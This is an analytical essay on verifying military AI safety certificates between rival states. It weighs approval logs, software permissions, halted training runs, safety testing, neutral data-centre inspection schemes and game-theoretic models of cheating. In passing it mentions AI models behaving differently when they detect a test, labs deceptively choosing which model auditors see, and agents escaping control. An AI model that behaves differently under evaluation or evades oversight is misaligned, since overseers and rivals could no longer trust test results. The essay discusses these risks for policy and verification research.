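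A state's incentive to cheat on a certificate depends on how much its own practice lowers the overall risk, not on how high that risk is. Suppose a careless rival has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe. A state that removes 2 points of independent risk from its own systems lowers the overall risk by only 1 point, because half the time the catastrophe happens anyway. Its private gain falls from 2 units to 1, and its temptation to cheat rises by the same amount. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), finds a similar "nothing left to lose" effect where danger persists after firms stop. In that case, a danger that is severe but no longer growing can't stop the race, and a higher constant danger prolongs it.

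Fear of a hazard encourages restraint more effectively when stopping removes the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, firms that start at the safety threshold can avoid the hazard completely by pacing, so in the worked example a hazard of 5% or more is enough to keep them pacing even if each can hide its progress indefinitely. A military practice that reliably prevented a known kind of failure would resemble this case, while general precautions in a world already full of dangerous systems would be closer to the case in the earlier paper.

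A frightened government also has to believe that the certified practice reduces the risk. If it thinks three months of testing cuts the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would have to value avoiding the catastrophe at more than 5,000 units before it would give up 5 units to honour a certificate. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Those could make a government more worried about superintelligence without persuading it that testing a drone agent for three months reduces the risk. Evidence that the testing had caught real failures would give the government more reason to certify honestly.

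## What a certifier or a rival could check

If a state has a reason to certify falsely, its certificate is credible only to the extent that somebody can check it. The state's own inspectorate can enter the air base, read the logs and question the engineers, but a rival has only satellites, spies and whatever the state agrees to show it.

A rival also needs to know how quickly the state could break its commitment. If the air force can drop a practice within hours, seeing that practice in place gives the rival little assurance.

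### A software permission and a halted training run

Suppose the air force certifies that its patrol agent can't send drones across the border. It also certifies that it stopped training its regional planner three months before the run was due to end.

The border limit may be one line in a settings file. An officer with the right password can delete it in a minute, and nothing changes outside the building. The rival would probably find out when a drone crossed the border, leaving it almost no time to respond.

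The air force could restart the training run nearly as quickly, but the planner would take another three months to finish, and thousands of chips would be drawing power during that time. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that large training runs are worth monitoring partly because they can leave evidence before the model is complete. If the rival noticed after two weeks, it would have about 11 weeks left to respond.

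The rival might not notice, though. A data centre that stops training one model can use its chips to train another or to run existing ones, so its power use may hardly change. The rival needs records from inside the data centre to learn what the chips are doing. Daley adds that computing power is only a warning sign of capability. Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, and some models gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run.

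### What each practice leaves behind

Approval rules leave logs and duty rosters. A log shows that an officer approved an order but not that the officer read it, although 60 approvals in a minute would strongly suggest that the officer didn't. Even without the logs, a rival that sees a drone turn towards a new target two seconds after the target appears can infer that no officer spent two minutes considering the order. But the air force could follow the rule on every patrol and drop it on the morning of an attack.

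Withheld affordances are easier to check when the limit is physical. An inspector can see that a computer has no link to the drone network, and can check again next month. If the agent has a link but lacks permission to use it, the inspector has to examine every account the agent might use, including undeclared ones.

A gate on use leaves very little evidence. The finished regional planner is a set of files, and from outside, an air force that isn't using them looks much like one that is using them secretly. An air force could copy the files to a command centre within hours. Officers might then need months of practice to get the most from the planner, which would give a rival some extra time.

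Records from three months of safety testing may describe a different model from the one in service. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage gives the example of a lab that deceptively chooses which model to show outside auditors. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so results can mislead even when the lab is honest.

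Nuclear inspectors had firmer evidence. Under a 1987 missile treaty, they measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to read models' inner workings directly, but those methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

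The table sets out rough judgements for the air force in the example.

| Practice | What leaves a trace | Who could see it | How quickly the air force could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each order | Approval logs, duty rosters, reaction times | Inspectors on the base; a rival only from how the drones behave | Minutes |
| Access withheld by a software permission | Account settings, access logs | Inspectors with access to the network | Minutes |
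| Access withheld by leaving out hardware | The missing cable or transmitter | Any inspector the air force lets in | Days or weeks |
| Finished model kept out of use | Records of where copies are running | Inspectors; a rival hardly at all | Hours, plus time for officers to learn to use it |
| Training halted | Chip use, power use, network traffic | Inspectors; a rival partly, and much better with agreed monitoring | Hours to restart, but weeks or months to gain capability |
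| Safety testing | Test records, staff time, results | Inspectors; a rival only if it may watch or repeat the tests | Nobody can undo a test, but it is out of date once engineers change the model |

### The trade-off between transparency and security

A rival could check much more if the air force let the rival's inspectors in, but even an honest air force might refuse. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons when arming wastes so much money. Their main answer is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no amount of monitoring does both.

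Inspectors who read the approval logs would learn whether officers approve every order. They would also learn how many drones the air force has, where they fly and how long the officers take to react, which is much of what a rival would need to plan an attack. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he worried they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies.

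The trade-off is worse when permitted and forbidden activities share a building. Daley uses a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a state can count a rival's silos without going inside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to examine the process to know which it is making. A data centre is somewhere in between, because the building is easy to see but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the air force. A monitor checking only the size of one training run could also learn how fast the state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

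Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is that a monitoring system should separate the fact that matters for compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the monitor collected and kept. He describes recent work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would hold up against a hostile state.

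He also thinks better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless data, including data a rival stored years earlier. The inspected state therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state can use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which worry the inspected state even more.

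A dispute of this kind helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would need inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests.

### Who could read a rival's safety case

A certifier would learn more from a safety case than from logs or power meters, but a safety case is also one of the most sensitive documents an air force could hand over. The one for the regional planner might describe how engineers trained the planner, what it can do and the conditions in which it fails. An enemy could use knowledge of those conditions to defeat it.

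For companies in one country, Carlsmith has in mind a regulator that doesn't build AI, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't make them. Adversaries may have no such neutral assessor, and each would expect its secrets to leak.

Carlsmith notes that if the careful state's methods leaked to a rival running an illicit project, they would speed up that project and shorten the time for which a pause was safe. The more fully the state had explained its methods, the more the leak would help the rival.

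He considers a few ways round the problem. The two states could share their methods freely, but the leader would give up any lead its algorithms had given it. They could stop all development and so have nothing to approve, but he thinks this is bad policy because nobody would have a way to resume safely. Or an AI could do the assessing, for example by reading the safety case in a sealed building, reporting only whether it passed, and then being erased. Both states would first have to agree that this AI was competent and honest, and they would be relying on it to judge whether another AI was safe.

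### Whether a national certifier would be enough

A state could let its own inspectorate read the safety case and publish only the verdict. This would protect the state's secrets, but a rival would have to trust the inspectorate instead of the air force, and both answer to the same government.

The inspectorate would still help against lies that the government doesn't know about, such as a squadron commander's false report that testing is complete. It would help much less against a government that wanted to deceive its rival, because the government could order the inspectorate to approve an agent or could withhold some agents from inspection.

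Even an honest certifier can miss a fraud. Brundage mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show how hard it is to verify claims about a technology as narrow as the car. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. American regulators certified the cars for years. The fraud came out after independent researchers used portable instruments to measure emissions from some of the cars on ordinary roads. Anyone with the equipment could have done the same with a rented car, but a rival can't obtain the patrol agent to test it.

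Brundage would add a worldwide system of rewards for people who expose false claims, for example by revealing that a military has secretly dropped the human in the loop it promised. Rewards would probably work better against faked testing than against changed permissions, because faking three months of testing requires dozens of engineers and officers to stay silent, while one person can change a permission alone. Brundage also warns that whistleblowers would need protection, particularly in armed forces, and that rewards could encourage people to spread disinformation.

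States could at least find out whether each other's inspectors are competent. Brundage takes inspiration from the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out methods of measuring underground nuclear explosions. He suggests starting with civilian AI, and thinks militaries might eventually test each other's systems directly. An air force could learn from such a trial that its rival's inspectors know how to run a shutdown test, but it still wouldn't know whether they would report a failure.

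### What may become checkable

A July 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that states can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. For rules about AI-enabled weapons, it finds that verification is "very limited" now and would still be "limited" after the same effort. These findings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can split a training run across many small sites and that militaries will use AI for their most secret work.

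The data-centre scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Equipment in the data centre records a cryptographic commitment to each piece of code and data that the chips use. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but can later prove that somebody has produced the same data and not a substitute.
2. The inspected state sends the data itself to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and continue to monitor.
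3. Programs there confirm that the data matches the commitments and check it against the agreed rules. The rival can add secret tests of its own.
4. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading chips already have features that could produce the commitments. Engineers could instead attach new devices to the network, which Harack and colleagues think might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install. Adding new features to the chips would take years, and a rival would find it hard to confirm that they had no hidden purpose.

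The scheme relies on a neutral building instead of a neutral assessor. That may be enough to check that a training run stayed below a certain size, or that the model in service is the one the engineers tested. It is less likely to show whether a safety case is convincing, because that takes judgement. Harack and colleagues leave open whether an agreement would need people to step in when automated checks gave unclear results.

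Weapons are harder to check because they move and their owners want to hide them. An air force that considers its AI chips essential in war won't want a rival to know where they all are. The patrol agent might be an intermediate case. If it runs in a data centre and sends orders by radio, inspectors could check the agent there, but they would learn little about any software on the drones themselves.

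When rivals can't check a state's promise, the state may try to give itself something to lose by breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That promise covers use rather than capability, so it resembles a certificate for approval rules or permissions. Making the promise public can help because a government that breaks it loses its reputation. But the paper warns that the gain from breaking it could far outweigh that loss, and that a later government may have different aims. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. The promise is more likely to work when rivals already doubt that the United States could gain such power or would want to use it against them.

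### A response window that shrinks

Suppose two countries can monitor each other's data centres and both have paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows why the same monitoring may not be enough a year later.

In Gan's example, the countries agree to pause for 36 months. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains fewer of these as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower starts cheating in month 12, it has four times its initial computing power and needs only 8.6 months to catch up. If it starts in month 24, it needs 5.7 months, so the response window has more than halved even though neither country's best model has changed.

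To work out when monitoring becomes too expensive, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't find out in time. A country caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window falls to about 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

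| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

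Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Each country then gains more by cooperating, so it is less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence to guide them, so the calibration is illustrative and the dates are not forecasts. When he replaces the risks in the game with the much more extreme ones from the scenario behind his model, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The window shrinks as long as computing power grows, and this result is more reliable than the dates. A cap on new chips would slow the shrinking, but it would be another limit to verify.

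A 32% chance of being caught in time also means a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. Those odds might deter a government that weighs its chances as Gan assumes, but they would be poor protection against a reckless or desperate one.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. If each country considered the loss of secrets as great a burden as the inspections themselves, the total burden would double, and in his example no agreement could begin.

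### Whether safety is easier to check than capability

In one respect, safety practices are easier to verify than capability limits. The air force can produce evidence that it tested an agent for three months, but a claim that it has no agent above a certain level covers everything it owns, including anything it might have hidden. Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but has great difficulty proving that it lacks one.

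The advantage shrinks if the certificate covers every agent that gives orders to drones, because the rival then has to rule out an undeclared one. The rival also wants to know that the agents won't escape control, but test records can't prove that something won't happen.

A rival checking a capability limit can at least count chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 advanced chips and can account for the use of 97,000, leaving at most 3,000 for a hidden project. A project with 3,000 chips would have 3% of the computing power of a paused leader with 100,000. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, it would need a little under three and a half years to catch up. This estimate depends on an accurate chip count, and secret research on algorithms is much harder to detect. But it gives a rival some idea of how bad an undetected breach could be, which nobody can estimate in a similar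 way for a permission that an officer can change in a minute.

Most safety practices would be easier for an honest national inspectorate to verify than a capability limit, but harder for a rival to verify. The main exception is a halt to training, which leaves some of the best evidence and takes the longest to undo, but is itself a form of restraint. A state that refuses capability limits would rather certify its permissions and approval rules, which are the hardest for a rival to check.

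Two air forces could make some of these practices easier to check by building them into hardware. For example, they could agree that their peacetime patrol drones will have no weapon fittings. Inspectors could see this, and refitting a whole fleet would take weeks. But each side would then be declaring a limit on what its drones can do.
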